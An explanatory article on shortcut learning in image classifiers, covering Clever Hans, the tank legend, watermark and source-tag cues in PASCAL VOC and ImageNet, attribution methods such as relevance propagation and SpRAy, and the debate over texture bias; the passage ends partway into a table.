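# Shortcut features that were discovered only after training, and whether the data could have revealed them

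## What is a shortcut feature, and why does a good test score hide it?

A shortcut feature is a cue that matches the right answer in one dataset but not in data from elsewhere. Machine learning systems learn from examples and often come to rely on such cues. Developers have often noticed this only after the system scored well. The problem is older than computers, and its best-known case is a horse that appeared to do sums for visitors in Berlin in 1904.

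### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him to the public every day for free. The horse answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, work out the weekday of a date and find the wrong note in a chord. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made deliberate signalling hard to believe. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks, found none and recommended further investigation.

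Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn and described them in *Clever Hans* (1911). He first showed Hans cards with numerals. Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 out of 31. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so fatigue or sulking could not explain the difference.

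Next he used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether he could see. Earlier trials with smaller blinders gave unclear results because Hans strained to look round them, and in about a third of those trials the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded.

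Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed this cue by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

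Hans's record at the exhibitions was real, but at nearly all of them the questioner stood in plain view and knew the answer. A hundred more exhibitions like these would have left everyone just as wrong. Watching more closely did not help much either. In his introduction to the book, Stumpf reports that spectators who had learned what kind of movement to expect kept coming back to dismiss the explanation.

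### Training, testing and the rules that pass both

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels attached to a collection of examples. A label is the answer for one example, such as "horse" or "no horse". A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, from the brightness of one pixel to the outline of an animal. The core feature is the evidence the task's designers meant the model to use, which for a horse classifier is the animal's shape.

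Developers usually check a model by scoring it on a randomly chosen part of the collection that they kept out of training. This same-source test set reveals when a model has merely memorized its training examples, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a quirk that runs through the whole collection, because a random split puts the quirk in both parts. One such quirk is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the label that comes from how people gathered the data and has nothing to do with the task. The link may vanish after a distribution shift, meaning that features and labels go together differently in later data than in the training data.

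*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a model might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Overfitting rules work on the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source. Shortcut rules work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. A shortcut feature is therefore one that helps on a same-source test set but fails beyond it. A model that gets right answers by using one is called a Clever Hans predictor.

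Their toy example has a small three-layer network separating pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so at least three rules solve the task: judge the shape, count the white pixels, or look at the location. All three rules work on test pictures from the same source, so a good score there can't show which one the network learned. It had learned location, and when the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing.

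The network could not have learned from those training pictures that people wanted it to go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, although in a case like this most people agree. They also note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a model takes a shortcut that the data allows therefore depends partly on the model.

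Later work has tried to tighten the definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey from late 2024, uses "spurious" more broadly than the definition above and distinguishes two origins. A link can arise from sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature. It can also exist in the world, as when waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are. The survey counts the watery background as spurious too if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant evidence and the bird would be the distraction, and the pictures alone can't show which task was meant.

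The field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut learning, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a test: during training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it adds none. In symbols, P(label | core, spurious) differs from P(label | core) in the training data and equals it later. Taken literally, this test excludes the stars and moons example. There the shape already determines the label completely, so location adds no information, but the network used location anyway. The 2020 definition covers that case, but its result depends on which outside data someone chooses for the second test.

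### The horse and the tag

In a made-up set of 1,000 images, half show horses, and a photographer's tag appears on 90% of the horse images and 10% of the others. One real image benchmark turned out to contain something similar.

| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 450 | 50 |
| No horse | 50 | 450 |

The rule "tag means horse" is right on 450 tagged horses and 450 untagged other pictures, or 900 out of 1,000. A test set from the same source has about the same proportions, so the rule scores about 90% there too. On new images without tags, half of them horses, the rule always predicts "no horse" and scores 50%, no better than guessing. If the correlation were reversed, with tags on 10% of the horses and 90% of the other pictures, the score would drop to 10%. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which accuracy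 is good on average but no better than guessing where the correlation is missing or reversed.

Suppose another model uses the animal's shape and classifies 85% of pictures correctly, whatever their source. The same-source test ranks it below the tag rule, so a developer who chooses by test score will choose the model that uses no information about the horse itself.

The 100 images in the collection that break the pattern could reveal the shortcut. They are 50 horses without a tag and 50 tagged pictures of something else, and the tag rule gets every one of them wrong. A model that judged by shape and made its mistakes at random would do no worse on them than on the rest. But an overall score combines them with all the other images, and nobody can score them separately without knowing which images have tags. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, sorts examples in this way. It takes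 the training examples in which a cue is present and the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model outputs the label that usually goes with the cue more often than it does where the cue is absent. Here that would mean comparing the 50 tagged non-horses with the 450 untagged ones. The tag rule outputs "horse" for all of the tagged ones and none of the untagged ones.

If the tag appeared on every horse image and no others, every image in the collection would have both the tag and the horse's shape, or neither. Only an edited image or one from elsewhere could have one without the other.

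### The tanks

Many introductions to the subject use a different example, a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, then failed on a new batch. Eventually someone noticed that the photographers had taken the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the pictures of empty woods in another, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

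The tank story probably never happened. Gwern collected versions going back to the early 1990s in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and could not find one that led to a report of the experiment. The versions contradict each other. The tanks were photographed in sunshine in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus and under clouds in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 retelling, while Marvin Minsky, in 2011, blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The Dreyfus article called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

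The tank story may come from two events in the 1960s. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk about a network that detected tanks. He suggested afterwards that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but his account doesn't mention anyone testing this. Separately, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. They reported no such failure, and related work from the same project used a processing step that removes absolute brightness. By Kanal's account, the method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Gwern infers that Fredkin had heard about this work, and that people who repeated his question eventually turned it into a finding. This is plausible but unproven, and it is hard to rule out a failure when the final reports were classified. Still, people who tell the story as fact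 have no source to cite. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger jefftk describes his own search for the origin. He found a widely reused dataset that looked like the source, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

Writers also misreport real experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives the right percentages, 89 and 6, but attributes the 6% to trials in which von Osten did not know the answer. In Pfungst's book, both figures come from the trials with blinders. Gwern found a similar error in accounts of a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Writers present the flaw as an accident, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier badly in 2016 to see whether people would notice.

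Gwern goes further and argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now standardize the brightness of images and vary it at random during training, and they often start from networks already trained on a million varied pictures. This is a fair answer for brightness, but these methods do much less about a tag in the corner, which is still there after the picture is brightened.

### Five ways to find out

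Someone could have learned about the tag in five broad ways, which differ in how much effort they take and in what they can establish.

1. Knowing the provenance, meaning where the data came from and how people collected, selected and labelled them. Someone who knows that one photographer supplied most of the horse pictures, and stamps his name on his work, can predict the problem without opening a file. The same kind of knowledge gives warning of annotation artifacts, the patterns that human or machine annotators leave in a dataset by the way they write or label its items.

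2. Looking at samples. In twenty horse pictures and twenty others, a viewer should see about eighteen tags in the first pile and two in the second. That is hard to miss, provided the viewer takes in the corners of the picture as well as the animal. Other cues are out of reach: Geirhos and colleagues mention fine-grained patterns in images that are almost invisible to the human eye and that networks use anyway.

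3. Computing statistics on recorded attributes. The table above is an example. It gives the tag's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and it gives it exactly. But somebody must first have thought of the tag and written down which images have one.

4. Training a probe model, a cheap model whose only purpose is to find out what information the dataset contains. One version is the partial-input baseline, which gets only part of each item: the corner of the photograph, say, or an answer without its question. If a probe reaches 90% from the corner alone, the corner gives away the label, whether or not anyone had thought of tags.

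5. Training and testing the full model. Developers can score it on data from elsewhere. They can draw an attribution map, a picture or list showing how much each part of an input is said to have contributed to the output. Or they can run an intervention test: add, remove or change one feature and measure how the output changes. Pfungst did this when he stayed bent over past the seventh tap.

Probe results need careful interpretation. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) trains a very simple probe, a logistic regression directly on the inputs, and treats unusually large weights as signs of a shortcut. This assumes that shortcuts are simple and real causes are complicated, but real evidence is sometimes simple too, and it would then also get a large weight. The form of the input also matters. A linear probe trained on the pixels of the stars and moons can solve the task by location, adding up the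 white in two opposite corners and subtracting the white in the other two. It cannot solve the task if it is given only the horizontal and vertical position of each object, because no single straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

A probe can also detect differences between whole datasets. Gwern recounts that Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier could guess better than chance which of several well-known datasets an image came from. This is evidence that the datasets differ, but it doesn't show how they differ or whether the difference will mislead any particular model.

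This makes the phrase "before training" ambiguous. Checking provenance, samples and statistics requires no trained model, but a probe has to be trained on the labels. In language tasks, the probe can be a network of the same kind and size as the full model, given half the input. A claim that a shortcut was detectable before training may mean before any model was trained, which is a much stronger claim, or only before the full model was trained. In either case, methods applied before the full model is trained can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether the model will use it. For example, a probe that detects the location of the stars and moons would give the same warning to developers of the three-layer network, which took the shortcut, and of a convolutional network, which could not have.

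## How were watermarks and source tags found in image classifiers?

The best-documented case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Computer vision researchers used it as a benchmark for years without noticing that about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that they were checking which parts of a picture two classifiers relied on when they found that one relied on the tag.

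### Two classifiers and one tag

That classifier used Fisher vectors, a method older than today's neural networks. It describes small patches of a picture by the edges in them, condenses these descriptions into a long list of numbers, and applies a linear rule to the list. It makes one list for the whole picture and seven for parts of it, including one for the bottom left quarter. The other classifier was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then adjusted to PASCAL's 20 classes.

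The Fisher vector classifier and the network did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest. Over all 20 classes the network was well ahead, at 72.1 against 60.0. The gaps on chairs and sofas were even narrower than the one on horses, so the horse result looks suspicious only with hindsight. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two classifiers' scores class by class, the classes that stood out were birds, dogs and sheep, not horses.

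In the attribution maps, the important pixels were on the horse and its rider for the network, but on the tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. They also compared test pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged pictures, while the network found about the same share in both. The tagged pictures were therefore not simply easier, because then the network should have done better on them too.

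Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one classifier took the shortcut. That classifier uses separate numbers for each part of the picture, which makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. PASCAL is also small and not very varied, whereas the network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses. The two classifiers differ in both design and training data, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

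The Fisher vector classifier used another shortcut besides the tag. It recognized boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

### How relevance propagation makes a map

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. A classifier's output for "horse" is a number, and the method divides that number among the pixels so that their shares add up to it. It begins at the output and works back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit hands its share back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

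R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the share, or relevance, of unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to it, typically the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. A unit that fed into several others gets the sum of the shares passed back from them. The total relevance stays the same at every step, and the process stops at the pixels.

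When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out, the formula divides by a number close to zero. One variant of the method, the ε-rule, prevents this by adding a small amount to the denominator. Another, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for the network. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used the ε-rule and a "flat" rule that spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The two maps of the tagged horse therefore come from different rules as well as different models.

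A relevance map divides a single output among the image's pixels. Changing a pixel would not necessarily lower the output by that pixel's share.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Checking maps one by one takes too long for a large collection, and the person checking may not know what to look for. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps:

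1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. In the horse study this was 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest. The algorithm writes the links as a matrix W and calculates L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. Groups with a few links between them give eigenvalues slightly above zero, and a sudden jump to larger values shows where the distinct groups end.
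4. Have a person look at the pictures in each group and decide whether what they share belongs to the object.

The Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on the hurdles of a show-jumping course in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape-format ones. When the researchers applied the same grouping method to the photographs themselves, they found one connected mass, arranged by scene and colour. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs similar overall.

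SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they went through maps for all 20 classes by hand. They had created it themselves while preparing the pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected its output.

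### Watermarks in ImageNet

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to study the groups of maps in each. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy with a score for how cleanly a class's maps separate into groups, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. They checked the ranking by examining the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good indicator of a suspicious cue, but some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained one.

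Many of the cues the researchers found were marks left by whoever supplied the pictures. One group of garbage truck pictures had the same watermark in the bottom left corner. Some carton pictures had Chinese characters across the middle and an Alibaba watermark at the bottom right, and some mountain bike pictures had a grey border and a watermark. Other cues were part of the scene, such as the mannequins wearing many of the stoles. For swimming trunks, the researchers objected to a group of pictures showing bare male torsos, but two other groups stood out more, and the pictures in both were good examples of swimming trunks. The method can't tell which groups are objectionable, so a person has to decide in the last step.

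Anders and colleagues then pasted some of these cues onto every validation picture from 100 classes to measure their effect on the network's accuracy. A jigsaw cutting pattern, which had been a cue for the jigsaw puzzle class, sharply reduced accuracy, and the Chinese characters also lowered it. The garbage truck watermark made little difference, even though the maps had highlighted it strongly. The Alibaba watermark also had little effect; it appears in many classes and is small enough that cropping would often have removed it during training.

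This test is demanding because a watermark might help the network recognize a garbage truck without being strong enough to make it classify a clear picture of a dog as one. Still, no one could tell the harmful cues from the nearly harmless ones using the maps alone.

The researchers also tested SpRAy on shortcuts they had planted. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. They then coloured all the test digits to see which networks relied on colour. The networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s and 9s fell below 30% accuracy, and SpRAy gave a clear warning for all five. It gave an equally clear warning for the network with coloured 1s, though colour affected that network much less. It gave no clear warning for the network with coloured 8s, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for 8s.

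Another of their experiments shows why such cues are hard to find by looking for unusual examples. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set and applied an existing method that looks for outliers in a network's internal activations. It did no better than chance at picking out the patched pictures. The same method worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and changed those labels to "aeroplane", as an attacker might. A picture of a frog labelled "aeroplane" differs from the rest of its class much more than a correctly labelled aeroplane with a patch does.

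### Is a highlighted watermark a shortcut?

The garbage truck result raises a doubt about attribution maps in general, because a map might highlight a watermark only for its brightness and sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark that always appeared in the same place. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a shortcut feature. In a balanced version, half of each had it. In a third, none did. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

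The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. A model that guesses at random gets 50%.

| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

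The models in the top row had learned the shortcut. They have the best same-source score in the table and lose 13 points when the watermark no longer indicates a dog. The models trained on balanced data do about equally well on all three tests.

If attribution maps show what a model has learned, they should differ between these two groups of models. Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods, including the ε and αβ versions of relevance propagation with the settings from the 2019 study. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was not, whichever data the model had been trained on. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, and the choice of 80/20 or balanced training data explained only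 2% or 3%. Models trained without any watermarks gave the highest values. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the watermark.

Next they reversed how brightness was stored, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information and the models classified them about as well, but under the ε-rule the watermark now received less importance than the same area without it. The encoding can matter because the propagation formula multiplies an input's value by a weight to get its contribution, so a pixel stored as zero gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had met the same problem with the black backgrounds of video games and switched to a different rule for the lowest layer. In the reversed test, the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more importance.

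Clark and colleagues used only one kind of network, left the methods at their default settings, and took absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. What the models had learned had a small but statistically clear effect, most visibly under the αβ-rule, and better settings might increase it. But they argue that tuning a method on known answers is usually impossible in practice, because nobody has marked the right pixels in advance, and that it could hide cues the annotators didn't know about.

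The experiment also doesn't reproduce the 2019 comparison, in which two models produced different maps of the same tagged horse. The tag was equally bright and sharp for both models, so its appearance can't fully explain the difference. But the researchers used different propagation rules for the two models, and Clark and colleagues found that the choice of rule can reverse a result. The maps are therefore weak evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag.

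The edited pictures are much stronger evidence, and they don't depend on any map. Removing the tag from a horse picture made the classifier stop detecting a horse, and adding the tag to a car picture made it detect one. The network's output barely changed when the tag was removed from the same horse picture. The idea of editing that corner came from the map, and nobody had thought of it before.

An intervention test needs this kind of comparison because an unfamiliar object can disturb a model that has never learned a shortcut. The models in the bottom row of the table had no chance to learn that watermarks go with dogs, yet their accuracy dropped from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared on most of the dogs and few of the cats. The car result is more convincing than a drop in accuracy would be, because the output changed to the class the tag goes with.

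A map can mislead even when it correctly shows that a model uses a watermark. The model may have to identify a translucent watermark and subtract it to detect the part of a dog underneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, which carries no information about the label but helps the model use the features that do. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted and forced the model to ignore it could make the model worse.

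### Comparing maps from several models

OSCAR compares maps from three networks instead of interpreting one network's maps alone (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*). The first is the network under audit. The second does the same task but was trained on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced. The third predicts the attribute itself, for example whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

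OSCAR divides every picture into regions and ranks them by their average importance in each network's map. It then takes each region's median rank over the whole test set to get one ranking per network. Finally, it calculates a partial correlation by removing whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the other two rankings and correlating the remainders. If these agree, the audited network relies on the same regions as the network that predicts the attribute, more than the task alone explains.

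In one experiment the task was to recognize blond hair, and 9,950 of the 10,000 training pictures showed blond women or men who weren't blond. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell as the researchers added more blond men and more women with other hair colours. All three networks process the same pictures, so subtracting the balanced network's ranking should also remove some of the importance that any map assigns to bright or sharp-edged areas. But Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The method also needs a label for the attribute on every training picture, so it can test a suspicion about gender but couldn't have discovered a copyright tag that nobody had recorded.

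In the same study, a simple probe could read a person's gender from the internal activations of both networks, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the skewed network and 0.97 for the balanced one. But the balanced network performed far better on its worst group. Both networks encoded gender, and the probe results gave almost no indication that the skewed network depended on it much more.

Taking a median over the whole test set can also hide shortcuts that occur in only some of the pictures, as members of the same group point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026). With the horse tag, for example, a corner that is the most important region in a fifth of the pictures and unimportant in the others would have a low median rank. Their new version compares the three networks' maps picture by picture and then groups the results,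 much as SpRAy does. In five image collections it found several groups with different patterns and error rates, but it still requires someone to name the attribute first.

### What the pictures and their sources would have shown

Someone could have found the horse tag without a trained model. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, a random sample of 20 should contain about four tagged pictures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1%. A similar sample from the other classes would have shown that the tag was specific to the horse pictures.

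PASCAL's annotations include a tight box around each horse, so someone must have opened every horse picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues suppose that the people who checked the data paid attention to the objects and ignored everything else. Annotators who have to draw a box around a horse have no reason to read the source tag in the corner. Someone asked only to list what the horse pictures had in common, apart from horses, would have had a much better chance of noticing the tag.

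Checking where the pictures came from would have given an even more direct warning. The tagged pictures all came from one online collection devoted to horses, so a table of sources against labels would have shown that one website supplied a large share of one class. Making that table would have required the people who gathered the pictures to record where each one came from.

One person could look for common cues in ImageNet by viewing 20 pictures from each of its 1,000 classes, which would take about 28 hours at five seconds per picture. This would catch marks as frequent as the horse tag, but it would miss a mark on 2% of a class about two times out of three. Finding and removing every affected picture would be a huge job, and Anders and colleagues consider it hopeless to do by hand.

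This kind of check would have missed the blue strips beside the aeroplanes, because they appear only in the padded squares that went into the network, not in the original photographs.

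## Do ImageNet classifiers rely on texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) claimed that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by their surface, such as fur or skin, and make little use of their outline. This claim was about ImageNet as a whole, whereas a watermark affects only the classes whose pictures carry it. Researchers commonly assumed at the time that successive layers of a convolutional network combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The texture claim became one of the best known in the field, but papers from 2025 and 2026 dispute what the experiment behind it measured.

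### A cat with elephant skin

Researchers already knew that networks did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. This is weak evidence that networks rely on texture, because a network trained on photographs may fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built fairly natural-looking pictures in which the shape matches one class and the texture matches another.

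They used style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the surface patterns of another. A photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin become a cat covered in elephant skin. The source pictures came from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and car. There were 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. For an animal, the texture was its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was usually many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly. They made 1,280 combinations, and in 1,200 of them the shape and the texture came from different categories.

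Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score for people and networks alike was:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An answer counts as a shape answer if it matches the shape's category and as a texture answer if it matches the texture's category. Other answers are left out.

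People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that many later studies use as their reference, had 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. Another ten people who were told to ignore the shape and name the texture still often named the shape.

The paper contains two reasons for caution. Many of the pictures were hard to recognize, so both people and networks often gave answers that the formula leaves out. When the researchers instead created the conflict by filling an object's silhouette with a different category's texture, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

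### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the architecture or the training images caused the bias. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the shapes mostly remain but the texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so the researchers concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet and not from the architecture.

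They also compared top-5 accuracy on the two collections, which is the share of pictures for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 92.9% on ordinary pictures and 16.4% on repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary ones, but it had an advantage on the ordinary ones because its training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise and low contrast, but less accurate on blurred pictures.

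### Recognizing pictures from small patches

One reason a network might not learn outlines is that it doesn't need them. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network could get without them. They modified ResNet-50 so that it processes each small patch of a picture separately and then averages the results. The score of a picture for class c is:

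score(c) = (1/n) Σ_p w_c · f(x_p)

Here n is the number of patches, f(x_p) is a list of 2,048 numbers computed from patch p alone, and w_c is the list of weights for class c. The formula only averages over the patches, so their arrangement doesn't affect the class score. For example, a picture of five loose wheels would get a higher bicycle score than a picture of a bicycle.

This network reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard 224-by-224 picture. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012. Geirhos and colleagues reported 70.0% for 9-pixel patches.

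The patches with the most evidence for a class often showed small shapes rather than textures. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because the people in tench pictures are usually anglers holding up their catch. For flamingos they showed beaks, and for book jackets lettering. The patch network's success therefore shows that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet images, whether or not it is texture.

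Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work this way. When they scrambled pictures in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered up parts of a picture, one at a time and together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart contributed almost independently to the classification, as they do in the patch network. In deeper networks such as ResNet-50, distant parts affected each other more.

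### How cropping and colour changes affect the bias

Training software usually crops each picture to a random part covering 8% to 100% of its area, then enlarges that part to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no outline. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured how such random changes, called augmentation, affect shape bias. Using only the centre of each picture instead of random crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

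They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. Accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
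| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + changes to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The last network chose the shape more often than the texture, even though it had never seen a repainted picture. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes was 30.5%, compared with 22.4% for the first network. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was more than five points lower, so it ranks below the network with the texture bias when the test pictures come from the same source as the training data.

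The training objective mattered less. One ResNet-50 was first trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated, and then its final layers were retrained on ImageNet labels. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's effect. Replacing convolution with attention, another way of combining information across a picture, made little difference.

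Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder for these networks to learn than texture. They trained networks from scratch on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, with either the large letter or the small one as the label. Networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Networks trained on ImageNet also contained shape information. A simple classifier applied to the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%, although AlexNet's own classifications matched the texture more often.

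### Removing one cue at a time

A network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it needs either of them in an ordinary picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and three others about the cue-conflict experiment. The borrowed textures also contain colours and small shapes. They cover the background as well as the object, so the pictures contain more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

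Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy is left. They remove texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by turning the picture grey. They disturb shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid is their test of global shape (the overall outline), and a 6 by 6 grid is their test of local shape, such as the form of a head or a wheel. Twenty people took part, and this time they chose from written category names.

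The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions.

| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
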